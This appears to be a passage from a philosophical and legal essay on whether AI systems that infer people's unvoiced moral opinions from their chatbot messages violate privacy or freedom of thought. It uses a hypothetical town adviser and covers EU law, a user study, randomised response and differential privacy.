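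Rumbold and Wilson argue that people waive a right only when they intend to. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car has not given the car away. Likewise, someone who publishes a fact waives her right to privacy over that fact and the conclusions she meant people to draw from it, but keeps her right over private facts she did not mean to reveal. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who hides a rare genetic disorder. To encourage donations to medical research, she posts her DNA online, unaware that specialists can detect the disorder in it. A specialist detects it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her right to privacy, even though she published the data herself.

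Rumbold and Wilson then imagine Annabel meeting Sherlock Holmes at a party, where he deduces the disorder from her stories and tells nobody. Their view implies that Holmes has also infringed her right, if he knew she wanted to keep the matter private and made an effort to work it out. They accept this, with qualifications. They use "infringe" to mean acting against a right, which other considerations can justify. People also have no duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing. The duty covers only facts that the person drawing the inference has reason to think were private and that the other person would want to keep private.

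Mainz finds the result too demanding. If Tim knows he won't be able to help inferring Jones's vote, he would seem to have some obligation to cover his ears when Jones mentions the truck. If Tim lacked the reasoning skills to make the inference, he might even have to avoid taking a logic course. Mainz also questions whether waiving a right has to be intentional. On some theories, consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate it without meaning to.

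The first objection is much weaker against a company than against Tim, because people draw conclusions about one another without trying, whereas a company can choose not to run the classifier. A capable language model may still register Ana's likely opinion while answering her question. Rumbold and Wilson describe a comparable case, in which the neighbours quarrel so loudly that one cannot help hearing them. One should still not listen closely to the details or repeat them. Similarly, developers who can't prevent a model from registering an opinion can refrain from extracting and storing it.

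Ana communicates a question about carers to the adviser. A listener could not reasonably take it as an announcement of her views on filial duty, let alone as permission to find them out. Mainz notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. But people who know about this practice have not thereby agreed to it, much less to a particular inference they did not foresee.

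Rumbold and Wilson's view counts especially strongly against a project that sets out to discover unavowed attitudes. A company can usually argue that it had no reason to think a fact was private, but these developers are looking for opinions precisely because residents have not expressed them. In a town where everyone says they accept the rule, the developers have good reason to think that a dissenter would rather the neighbours did not know. They have that reason even if they don't know whether a particular dissenter is silent by choice, like Ana, or from fear, like Chen.

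However, this protection does not cover all four residents equally, because Rumbold and Wilson exempt judgements of character. They argue that the moral community decides whether a person is wise or morally upright. Ana's and Chen's opinions of the rule are facts that they can share or keep to themselves. Saying that Dina treats daughters unfairly is closer to a judgement of advice she gave openly, and her friends may make that judgement without her permission. Ben's occasional feeling that old people's wishes count for less is a fact about his inner life, but calling him prejudiced is a judgement of his character.

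### Whether statistical evidence is different

Looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device is a standard example of a privacy violation. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) asks whether inferring the safe's contents from statistics could be just as bad. The two seem to differ in what their evidence justifies. Seeing a document can justify believing what it says, while a statistical inference ("most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so this is probably a G") may justify only a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. If violating privacy required evidence good enough for outright belief, statistical inferences would never violate it.

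Munch takes the reasons why privacy violations are wrong and checks whether they apply when someone learns only that something is very probable. One reason is that people may later misuse the information. Customers who were 95% sure that Chen rejected the rule would take their business elsewhere almost as readily as if they had read it in his diary. Marmor's concern with self-presentation leads to the same result, because Ana has little control over how she appears to someone who is nearly certain of what she thinks. Munch concludes that there is no principled reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently when they are about equally strong. Which inferences violate privacy would depend on which account of why privacy violations are wrong is correct.

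Mainz replies that the Inference Principle explains why people object to the X-ray and not to the statistics, since the statistician starts from information he obtained legitimately. This reply works only for someone who already accepts the principle, and it doesn't explain why using the X-ray is illegitimate. If the X-ray is illegitimate because it exposes people to misuse of their secrets, an accurate inference exposes them too. Thomson's explanation would serve Mainz better, because she thought that an intruder typically uses, without permission, something that belongs to another person. Tim uses only what Jones told him. The company has Ana's permission only if she allowed it to use her messages for this purpose as well as for answering her questions.

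The requirement of similar strength limits what Munch's argument supports at present. An X-ray image of a document is close to conclusive, but the classifier in the earlier example was often wrong about the residents it flagged. More accurate systems would make fewer of these errors, but their inferences would also be closer to looking in the safe, so developers cannot answer the privacy objection by improving accuracy.

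### Weak and false inferences

One resident whom that classifier wrongly flagged might be a baker who sincerely believes in the duty and has nothing to hide. The company used the same method to draw a false conclusion about him and a true one about Ana.

On the access account, the baker has lost no privacy, because nobody can know something false. But Munch thinks someone can violate the right to privacy even while reaching only false conclusions. He imagines a woman who reads another person's diary but reasons so badly that all the beliefs she forms about its owner are false. She has still inquired into something that was none of her business. If running the classifier is a wrongful inquiry, the baker can complain of it as much as Ana can. On Marmor's control account, he may have an even stronger complaint, since anyone who sees the result will get a false impression of him.

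Mainz stipulates that the inferences he defends are correct, and he finds it strange that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy. He would have to say the baker's complaint is about something else, such as damage to the baker's reputation. This position is coherent, but it gives developers no way to treat the baker and Ana differently, because developers who could tell which flags were false would remove them.

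Rumbold and Wilson's answer is less obvious. The right they describe covers private facts, and the baker's supposed dissent isn't a fact. But they say Holmes infringes Annabel's privacy by trying to deduce her condition, and he could have tried and failed. The baker would have a privacy complaint only if the right also covers failed attempts.

Weak inferences raise the question of how much confidence it takes to violate privacy. If a single message moved the estimate that Ana rejects the rule from 30% to 35%, Mainz would see no violation, nor would he at 99%. Rumbold and Wilson could say that nobody has yet obtained her private information, though someone who kept collecting messages to find out would be trying to obtain it. For Munch, it would depend on whether such a small change engages the concerns behind privacy. A customer would be unlikely to leave Chen's shop over five percentage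 points, but a firm making decisions about thousands of people might routinely act on such differences. Munch calls this kind of privacy "credal privacy" and does not say how much confidence is too much.

Strong evidence can also be misleading. Munch mentions a gay man who, on the available evidence, is almost certainly not gay. Munch leaves open whether this man has lost any privacy. He may seem to have lost none, because the conclusion that he is not gay is false, or to have lost some, because it is true that the evidence makes that conclusion probable.

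### Contextual integrity

A company that infers Ana's opinion could use it only to answer her next question, or could let it influence what the adviser tells her neighbours. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses this difference. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, she denies that privacy applies only to a separate private sphere. In her view, each social setting has norms about how personal information may flow. These norms depend on the type of information, the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Someone who moves information against those norms can violate the right to privacy even if the information was never secret.

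A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer. In the town, Ana is the sender, and she and her mother are the subjects. The adviser is the recipient, and Ana shares information about the care of a parent in exchange for advice. Some inferences are appropriate in this setting. If Chen's messages suggest that he is exhausted, a good adviser would notice and ask about it, as a good doctor would. Contextual integrity therefore gives no general reason against inferring what people have not stated, whereas Rumbold and Wilson's view gives a reason against it whenever the person would want to keep the inferred information private.

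It is harder to say whether what someone confides to a chatbot should be allowed to affect how the model behaves towards others. The professions offer a partial precedent. A counsellor who has listened to many daughters who feel guilty will probably advise the next one better, and her earlier clients have no grounds for complaint as long as she doesn't repeat their stories. Similarly, an AI adviser could learn from Ana's conversations how to explain the cost of care or how to respond to a worried daughter.

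The precedent is weaker for Ana's opinion of the rule. She sent questions about carers, but the information passed on would be a conclusion about her moral views, which is a different type of information. She sent the questions to get help with her mother, and the developers would be using them to decide what the town's moral standard is. The recipients also matter, because the adviser talks to her neighbours, the people she keeps her opinion from. If a counsellor used what her clients told her in confidence to persuade the rest of the town that the rule mattered less than everyone pretended, she would be going beyond what they came to her for, even if she named nobody.

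The theory is hard to apply to chatbots because they are new, and people bring expectations to them from friendship, medicine and web search, which have different norms. If common practice sets the norm, companies could make almost any use of conversations appropriate by persisting in it. Rumbold and Wilson face a similar problem, because they make the duty depend on what someone could reasonably expect another person to want. They reply that a society's most common norms cannot define a reasonable expectation, and that one must also consider whether the person may belong to a minority with different norms. Their example is a photograph of an Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down, which her neighbours in an English village might see no harm in sharing.

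The same reply applies in the town. The 700 residents who believe in the rule lose little if the adviser absorbs their moral opinions, since they express them anyway. But a norm based on what most residents would accept would ignore the other 300. Until people have clearer shared expectations of chatbots, there is a good case for letting a model learn general skills from conversations, but a much weaker one for letting it carry over a moral opinion it inferred from someone without asking them.

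### How users react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues collected evidence about such expectations in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026). They built the Reflective Layer, a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history, links each inference to the messages behind it, and estimates how sensitive it is using questions based on contextual integrity.

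Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States spent about 15 minutes exploring what the tool had inferred about them. The inferences fell into six categories, such as goals, relationships and psychological traits. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. This gave 12 inferences per person and 215 in total, as one was missing. Participants rated each inference on five-point scales, then discussed in interviews who should be able to use the inferences.

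The 18 participants were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 for interest and 1.67 for upset. Some compared the tool to a journal or said it helped them know themselves. The average comfort rating for the inferences was about 4, but 14 participants gave a low comfort rating to at least one inference.

Participants were least comfortable with the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. Fifteen participants raised concerns about how the system could have known such things. Participants were also uncomfortable when the tool misrepresented them, for example by treating a single request as a habit or mistaking details in a pasted job description for facts about the user. Of the 215 inferences, participants judged 22 to be both inaccurate and uncomfortable,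 and 15 to be accurate but uncomfortable. They also objected when the system used something in a way that did not match their reason for typing it. One participant had brainstormed ideas for an acting class and did not want the system to record acting as an interest.

Average comfort depended strongly on who would use the inference:

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | Inferences about relationships | Inferences about interests |
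|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Monteiro and colleagues point out that each recipient came with a typical use, so the ratings cannot show whether the recipient or the use mattered more. The pattern fits contextual integrity, because participants accepted the same inference in one context but not in another. An inference about Ana's views on housing her mother would probably fall under relationships, the category participants were most protective of. But the study did not cover using inferences about one person to shape a model's answers to someone else, so the ratings for the platform do not show that users would accept that.

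Even if the 18 participants had been a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with anything from about 55% to 91% of users finding at least one inference uncomfortable. They came from a university participant pool, social media and personal referrals, were very familiar with AI, and mostly used it every day. People who would never give a research tool their chat history could not take part, and they may be the ones who mind inference most. The setting was also unusually safe, because participants saw the inferences first and chose which ones to share with the researchers. Their curiosity about their own profiles is therefore a poor guide to how they would feel if someone else, such as a neighbour, read them.

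A larger sample would fix some of these problems, but it could not settle whether people have a right against such inferences. People can be comfortable with something that violates their rights, especially if they think it is unavoidable, and uncomfortable with something that doesn't, such as a friend's correct guess. They can also give up a right they have. One participant was comfortable with the platform's use of inferences because they had "consented and signed away that violation", which makes sense only if they had a right to give up.

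Rumbold and Wilson's argument depends on what a company can reasonably expect people to want, and contextual integrity depends partly on what people in a setting accept. On both points, the study suggests that permission to use an inference for better answers does not extend to advertisers. If even people who use chatbots daily were surprised by what a system could conclude from their messages, it is implausible that less experienced users consent to such conclusions by typing.

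One participant said that an inference related to gender identity, drawn from legal records, felt like a bit of a violation in the current political climate. Whether that person had a right not to have the inference made does not depend on how many of the other 17 participants were curious about the inferences made about them.

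## Freedom of thought and the choice to keep moral views unspoken

When Ana repeats the customary words about duty, she keeps her opinion private and spares her neighbours an argument. An AI system that acted on the town's unspoken opinions might cause such arguments even if it named no one.

### Nagel's case for reticence

Thomas Nagel defended leaving things unsaid in his 1998 essay "Concealment and Exposure", which appeared amid detailed American media coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. As Metapsychology's review explains, he starts from the chaos of people's inner lives, which contain more thoughts and impulses than others could deal with. He argues that people can get along only if they hold much of this back and tactfully ignore much of what others let slip. Otherwise private thoughts would keep causing quarrels, and the public would scrutinize everyone's thoughts.

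Reticence can help people avoid conflict even when everyone knows what is going unsaid. In a talk, *The Structure of Open Secrets*, Berstler (2023) quotes Nagel's view that people can leave a fact everyone knows out of what they must respond to together, as long as they don't acknowledge it. Berstler's paper of the same title describes a family whose grandmother left a will that unfairly favours her son Chet. All the relatives know it is unfair and know that the others know. For years they tell one another that it was fair, because confronting Chet would drive him away.

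Suppose the family uses an AI assistant that has learned from their private messages what they think of the will. When one of them asks how to split the cost of a headstone, it proposes that Chet pay most of it. The assistant hasn't named anyone or told the relatives anything they didn't know. But Chet will demand a reason, and the others will have to defend a judgement they had avoided voicing. Anonymity would protect each relative from blame, but it wouldn't preserve the silence that kept them on speaking terms.

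The town is different because its dissent is not an open secret. Berstler distinguishes open secrets from pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately think. Each of the 300 dissenters may believe that almost nobody agrees with them. If so, an adviser that gave less weight to duty would give residents new information, which some would welcome. Nagel's argument applies better to people like Ana, who is silent out of tact, than to Chen, who is silent out of fear.

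Even tactful people act on what others leave unsaid. A host who knows that two guests are feuding seats them apart without mentioning it. The adviser could likewise tell an exhausted woman about respite care without commenting on the town's rule. Some groups have a stricter convention, which Berstler calls an exclusion norm, that forbids members from treating something they know as a reason for action in certain settings. For example, a hiring committee may agree to ignore where candidates earned their doctorates. If Ana's neighbours suspected her opinion and quietly stopped pressing her about her mother, she would probably be grateful. She would have more reason to object if the council used her opinion to revise what the town expects of everyone, since her silence was meant to avoid that collective response.

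Nagel's argument therefore counts against using unspoken attitudes to set a shared standard, but hardly against using them to treat someone considerately. Its force also depends on what the silence protects. Nagel recognises, as Gardner notes in a review of *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, that people have used appeals to privacy to hide abuse. Berstler considers open secrecy especially dangerous because the rule against mentioning the secret is itself unmentionable and so hard to change. MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* quotes her calling such norms "often moral disasters".

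Nagel also thinks public institutions should not try to dispel private prejudice, a position that Metapsychology's reviewer thinks many advocates of social justice will find fatally flawed. On Nagel's view, the council should not use the adviser to try to rid Ben of his feeling about old people. But that does not give the council a reason to let the adviser copy the feeling, which would bring a private prejudice into a public institution.

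But Nagel does not want all moral disagreement kept quiet. In a passage Gardner quotes, he says the important battles include "how people are required to treat each other". The duty to house a parent falls under that description, so Nagel could welcome an open argument about it. The adviser would change what residents hear about their duties without anyone having argued the matter openly.

### The three elements of freedom of thought

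People who break the convention Nagel describes may meet some disapproval. International law protects thought much more strongly, chiefly through Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) identify at least three things the right forbids: forcing people to reveal their thoughts, penalising people for them, and impermissibly altering them. Shaheed, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed a fourth element in his 2021 report *Freedom of thought*, that states must create conditions in which people can think freely.

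The council would probably breach the ban on forced revelation if it made residents state their view of the rule before they could use the adviser. If it refused Chen a market stall because a model had classed him as a dissenter, it would be penalising him for a thought. Shaheed's report mentions the punishment of "real or inferred thoughts", so a resident the model had misclassified could complain too.

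It is harder to say when an adviser impermissibly alters thoughts. The drafters of the Covenant agreed that the right should not prohibit ordinary persuasion, and telling a woman that she may consider a care home looks like ordinary persuasion. An adviser that used what it had inferred about her guilt to wear down her belief in the duty would come closer to manipulation.

Courts have rarely had to work out these distinctions. For centuries lawyers saw no need to protect thoughts that nobody could discover, and an English judge reputedly said in 1477 that thought could not be tried because even the Devil did not know it. O'Callaghan and Shiner introduce a survey of eighteen countries and three regional treaties in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*. Among the domestic courts, only those of Japan and Colombia have given the right specific content. The table compares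 four national formulations of the right, and its last column applies them to a system that reads Ana's messages to find out what she thinks of the rule.

| Country | Formulation | Would it cover the inference about Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | The state and third parties should not access or discover a person's thoughts without consent | Probably, even if a private company made it |
| Japan | Nobody may compel a person to confess a particular thought | Probably not, because nobody compels her |
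| Türkiye | The constitution prohibits forced disclosure of thoughts | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Canada | Case law is beginning to recognise a protection against unduly intrusive or inappropriate investigation of thoughts | It would depend on how intrusive the analysis was |

The Colombian wording concerns what the investigator does, while the Japanese and Turkish wording concerns what the person has to do. Disagreements about AI inference are often about which of these the right should cover.

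### Why the scope of an absolute right is contested

The rights to privacy and to freedom of expression are qualified. A state may limit them for a good enough reason, such as public safety, if the limit has a legal basis and is proportionate. Freedom of thought is generally understood to be absolute, so no reason can justify infringing it. A court applying a qualified right can accept that an interference took place and then weigh the reasons for it, whereas a court applying an absolute right decides only whether the right covers the conduct.

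A broad reading of the right to freedom of thought has consequences that few people would accept. The Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, an account of a lecture by the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, lists critics' counterexamples, including witnesses' duty to testify, coercive psychiatric treatment and parents' education of their children. A court that makes a witness say what she remembers forces her to reveal a thought. Ligthart and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Malcolm Evans's warning that a broad absolute right could outlaw advertising.

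One way to avoid such results is to limit what counts as a thought. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly stated that Article 9 covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, uses this formula to argue that the right mainly protects thoughts that strongly affect how a person lives. The court has treated an intention to vote for a party as inner thought, but Ligthart doubts that a preference for tea over coffee would qualify. Ana's reasoned view of what children owe their parents would have a good chance of qualifying. Ben's passing feeling about old people probably would not, though he may dread its discovery more than Ana dreads the discovery of her view.

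Bublitz objects that the court developed the formula in cases about acting on beliefs, where there is good reason to be strict because people may claim exemption from a general rule, such as military service. An unexpressed thought requires no exemption and seldom affects anyone else. Ligthart replies that Article 9 refers to manifesting only religion or belief, so "thought" in the court's formula must mean inner thought. This is a fair reading of the wording, but as he acknowledges, the court has not applied the formula in a case about protecting inner thought, so the point remains open.

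Bublitz would define thought broadly and ask how serious the interference is, considering both the importance of the thought and the intrusiveness of the method used to detect it. Ben's feeling might then have protection against a compulsory brain scan but not against a friend's guess. This test fits AI inference better, since many people object to the method. But judges would have to decide, with little precedent, whether combing through two months of someone's messages is more like the scan or the guess.

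### Whether inference counts as revelation

Ana has not revealed her opinion in the ordinary sense. She asked about carers, and a system inferred her opinion from that. Some scholars think the right should protect her anyway, because she loses the choice to keep her opinion to herself whether someone forces her to state it or infers it. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) uses the term "behavior-reading" for inferring inner states from what people do, buy, write and like, and treats it as a threat to freedom of thought alongside brain-reading.

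McCarthy-Jones also argues that some of the material such systems read is thought. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner constantly relies on it, can easily consult it and automatically trusts its contents. He would therefore give internet searches and diaries the same absolute protection as thoughts in the head. Ana may be thinking in this sense when she works through her worries with the adviser. Reading her messages to find her moral opinion would then resemble reading her diary, although the adviser, unlike a diary, replies to her and belongs to a company.

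The argument is much stronger for some messages than for others. A woman who spends an evening with the adviser deciding what she owes her mother is using it to think, while a man who asks for the price of a care home is only looking up a fact. Clark and Chalmers's conditions are also hard to meet, since a user who checks the adviser's answers with her sister does not automatically trust them. In a chapter that O'Callaghan and Shiner summarise, McCarthy-Jones and a co-author propose giving absolute protection to external thought only when it relates to self-government, and to thinking in conversation only when it concerns the search for truth.

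On the opposing view, people routinely infer each other's thoughts from their conduct, and no absolute right could forbid it. Friends guess what is on each other's minds, and teachers notice which pupils are bored. Criminal courts infer from a defendant's actions whether a killing was intentional. If inferring a thought were the same as forcing someone to reveal it, and forcing someone to reveal a thought could never be justified, murder trials would violate human rights. O'Callaghan and Shiner think the most coherent approach is to protect thoughts absolutely until people manifest them, and after that to give them qualified protection through rights such as privacy and expression.

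That division does not settle Ana's case, because she has manifested her questions but not her opinion. A defender of absolute protection can say that her opinion remains unmanifested no matter how many clues point to it. But the same is true of the defendant's intention, so this reply would again rule out the murder trial. A right that allows exceptions handles both cases better, because it lets a court infer intention when someone has died and still requires a company to justify searching thousands of conversations for moral opinions that no one chose to express.

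Ligthart and colleagues reach a similar position on mental privacy, which they define broadly as a right not to reveal any unexpressed mental state. They observe that qualified rights already protect it and that absolute protection would need a compelling justification. They allow that such a justification may exist for some mental contents, such as political opinions. A moral opinion that would set a person against the whole town seems close to that example.

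### Inferred belief before the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that people can reveal a belief without stating it. In *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008), a lawyer had to take an oath before he could practise in Athens. Under the procedure, he was presumed to be an Orthodox Christian, and he had to say that he was not to make a solemn declaration instead. The court found a violation of Article 9, holding that people have a right not to disclose their religion and that the state may not oblige them to act in a way from which others could infer whether they hold religious beliefs.

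Both sides of the dispute can cite this judgment. It treats inference as a route to disclosure, but the wrong it identifies is the obligation to act. Ana does not have to write to the adviser. If the council made the adviser the only way to apply for home care, her position would be much closer to the lawyer's, because she would have to supply the messages from which a model could infer her opinion.

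*Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010) concerned a member of the Alevi community whose identity card gave his religion as Islam. He asked for the card to say Alevi, but the authorities refused. By the time of the judgment, Turkish law allowed people to ask for the religion box to be left blank. The court still found a violation because the card had the box at all. A blank box would set its holder apart from people whose cards named a religion, so even declining to answer would convey something.

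The same difficulty could affect an opt-out from moral inference. In a town where everyone professes the rule, neighbours might see dissent in a resident's request not to have her messages analysed. The reasoning in *Sinan Işık* suggests that the council would protect her better by not analysing anyone's moral opinions than by letting her opt out.

Both judgments concerned religion and public authorities, and neither involved a computer's estimate. The Convention binds states, so the council would have to comply with it directly. The Convention would affect a private developer mainly through laws that states adopt to protect people from one another.

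### Which European Union rules would reach the adviser

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies as well as public bodies, generally prohibits processing personal data that reveal certain sensitive facts, including political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. Exceptions include cases where the person gives explicit consent or has manifestly made the data public. The second exception could cover a resident who publicly campaigns for the rule, but not Ana, who has not made her opinion public.

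In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered whether the legal protection for sensitive data covers facts that someone has to deduce. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published information from the declarations online. This could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might work out the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such information counts as processing sensitive data, even though the declaration never mentions sexual orientation.

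A 2023 judgment against Meta, the owner of Facebook, added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. If the GDPR protects moral opinions, this helps the baker whom the classifier wrongly flagged as a dissenter, because the developers could not use the error as a defense.

The GDPR's list of specially protected data does not mention moral attitudes, and it is uncertain whether Ana's view of one family duty amounts to a philosophical belief. If her view doesn't, the developers would still need a legal basis for analysing her messages, but they could try to show that their legitimate interests outweighed hers.

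Protecting deduced facts could also make almost any data count as sensitive once a capable model can draw conclusions from them. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) argues against giving up legal categories of data for this reason. It rejects the assumption that AI can infer anything of interest from anything people reveal, and holds that an inference needs a valid path to a justified belief. A regulator could apply this by asking what evidence connects questions about care homes with rejection of the rule. One question about prices would be weaker evidence than two months of conversation and a correlation tested in the same town.

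The EU's AI Act is more specific and probably would not cover the adviser. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals and infer such things as their political opinions or their religious or philosophical beliefs. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice, whereas the adviser works from the content of what residents write. A version that inferred Ana's beliefs from her tone of voice could fall under the ban, but one that transcribed her speech and analysed only the words probably would not. Under the Act, inferring the same opinion could therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on the kind of evidence the developer used.

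In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have largely undone the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal but kept a new exception for AI developers whose data contain sensitive information despite their efforts to avoid collecting it. Developers would have to remove any such information they found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it from being disclosed or used to produce outputs. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text, which may differ from the Commission's.

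The exception, as the Commission drafted it, might help a company whose general-purpose model had picked up residents' beliefs by accident, but not the town's developers, who want to find those beliefs and use them to shape the adviser's answers.

The GDPR applies most clearly while the developers analyse messages and store an estimate for each resident, and less clearly to the finished adviser. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, directly or through its answers, is insignificant. An adviser that had retained Chen's opinions would fail this test, but one that had retained only a general tendency to give duty less weight might pass. The GDPR would then not apply to its operation, even if the developers had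 broken the law when they inferred the opinions behind that tendency.

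## Whether anonymous pooling answers the privacy objection

The developers have a reply to the residents' complaints about privacy. To decide how much weight the adviser should give to duty, they need to know only that 30% of the town rejects the rule, not that Ana does. If they could learn that figure without anyone learning her opinion, it is hard to see what privacy she would have lost.

### Counting dissenters without identifying them

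Survey researchers can get such a figure using randomised response, a method Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 that uses chance to hide each person's answer. In a simple version, every resident privately flips a coin before saying whether they reject the rule. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails.

If p is the share of residents who reject the rule, the expected share who say yes is

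P(yes) = 0.5p + 0.25.

About half of the 300 dissenters, or 150 people, truthfully say yes. Around 500 residents answer at random, and 250 of them say yes. In total, 400 of the 1,000 residents say yes, or 40%, and (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 recovers the dissenters' actual share of 30%.

A customer who saw Chen's yes could not tell whether he meant it or the coins had produced it, but the answer is still some evidence. A dissenter says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, so a yes triples the odds that Chen is a dissenter, from 3:7 to 9:7. This raises the probability from 30% to 56%.

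The coins also make the estimate less accurate. Even if all 1,000 residents followed the instructions, the estimate would fall between about 25% and 35% in 19 surveys out of 20. Distrust would cause a larger error. If a third of the dissenters said no whatever the coins showed, the expected share of yes answers would drop to 32.5% and the estimate to 15%.

The list experiment builds on the same idea but needs no coins. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) explains the method before applying it to language models. In the town, the council would randomly divide residents into two groups of 500. The first group would read four statements on ordinary matters, such as whether the town needs another bus, and each person would report only how many they agreed with. The second group would do the same with those four statements plus a fifth, that adult children should not have to house their parents.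 If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.3 would mean that 30% agreed with the fifth.

This works only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they respond to the other four. It also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, because an answer of 5 reveals that they agree with the fifth. Researchers therefore mix statements that most people accept with statements that most reject. The method needs large samples too. If individual counts typically differed from the average by about one statement, the margin of error in this town would be roughly 12 percentage points either way.

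Chupilkin notes that researchers have used list experiments to measure racial prejudice and support for insurgents, so they might detect Ben's disowned attitude as well as Chen's suppressed one. Neither method would reveal Dina's attitude, because she would honestly give the wrong answer. Ana could take part safely, but she had not kept quiet for safety reasons.

### Differential privacy

Simply deleting names protects people much less. In the late 1990s Massachusetts released the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependants without names or addresses. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor's record by matching the data with the voter register.

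Totals can also reveal a person's opinion. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how someone can do this by subtracting one total from another. If the council answered that 300 residents reject the rule, and that 299 residents other than Chen reject it, anyone could work out that Chen rejects it. Refusing to answer suspicious questions is not a reliable solution, because a refusal can itself reveal information.

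Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for avoiding such leaks. Let M be a method that turns data into a published result, with some randomness. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. The method is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the result could not depend on anybody's data, so it would be useless.

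Ligett (2016) gives the proof for the two-coin survey in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*. Chen says yes with probability 3/4 if he rejects the rule and 1/4 if he doesn't, and the probabilities are reversed for no. The largest ratio between the probabilities of the same answer is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. His yes raised the odds that he is a dissenter by the same factor.

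The council could choose a smaller ε by having residents answer truthfully only one time in ten. The ratio would then be 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and ε would be 0.2. Chen's answer would reveal almost nothing, but the margin of error would grow to about 31 percentage points, too large for the result to be useful in a town of 1,000.

Repeating the survey weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. If the council ran it three times with new coin flips and Chen said yes each time, the odds that he is a dissenter would rise by a factor of 27, bringing the probability to 92%.

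A council that residents trusted could get a much more accurate figure at the same ε by collecting truthful answers and adding a small random number to the total. The result would typically be off by only about one person, but the council would have to hold a file of everyone's opinions. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have successfully used differential privacy.

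As Ligett sets out, nothing computed from a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee. If the developers set the adviser's behaviour using only the noisy total, residents could question it for years without learning anything more about Chen's answer. Residents could not assume the same of an adviser trained directly on their messages.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much people can be affected by the inclusion of their own data in an analysis, but not what others may conclude about them from the findings. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would rise whether or not she took part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. The finding may also help her by giving her a reason to quit.

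The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose 200 volunteers let the developers read their messages and say what they think of the rule. The developers use these data to fit a differentially private classifier, which would have turned out almost the same without any one volunteer. If Ana refuses to take part, the developers can still run the classifier on her messages and conclude that she probably rejects the rule. The privacy guarantee doesn't apply to that conclusion because her data weren't used to fit the classifier.

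Many of the researchers who developed differential privacy regard this as the correct result. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) responds to analysts who tested the US Census Bureau's new privacy system in a working paper. The analysts had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. They found the predictions as accurate with the differentially private data as with the older data, and concluded that the system might not fully protect privacy. Bun and colleagues replied that the system had worked as intended, because analysts could learn a pattern in the population without exposing anyone who had answered the census. They argued that calling this a privacy violation would mean treating science as an attack on privacy.

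They are right that the finding does not reveal a fault in the system, but their argument conflates learning a pattern with applying it to someone. They point out that scientists knew smoking causes cancer before a certain 40-year-old smoker was born. Somebody still has to use that knowledge to draw a conclusion about him, and Ana objects only to the equivalent step in her own case. They also say that such a prediction is not about the individual, because it would change if she moved or changed her name. But a detective's conclusion is still about the suspect, even though it too would change with different clues.

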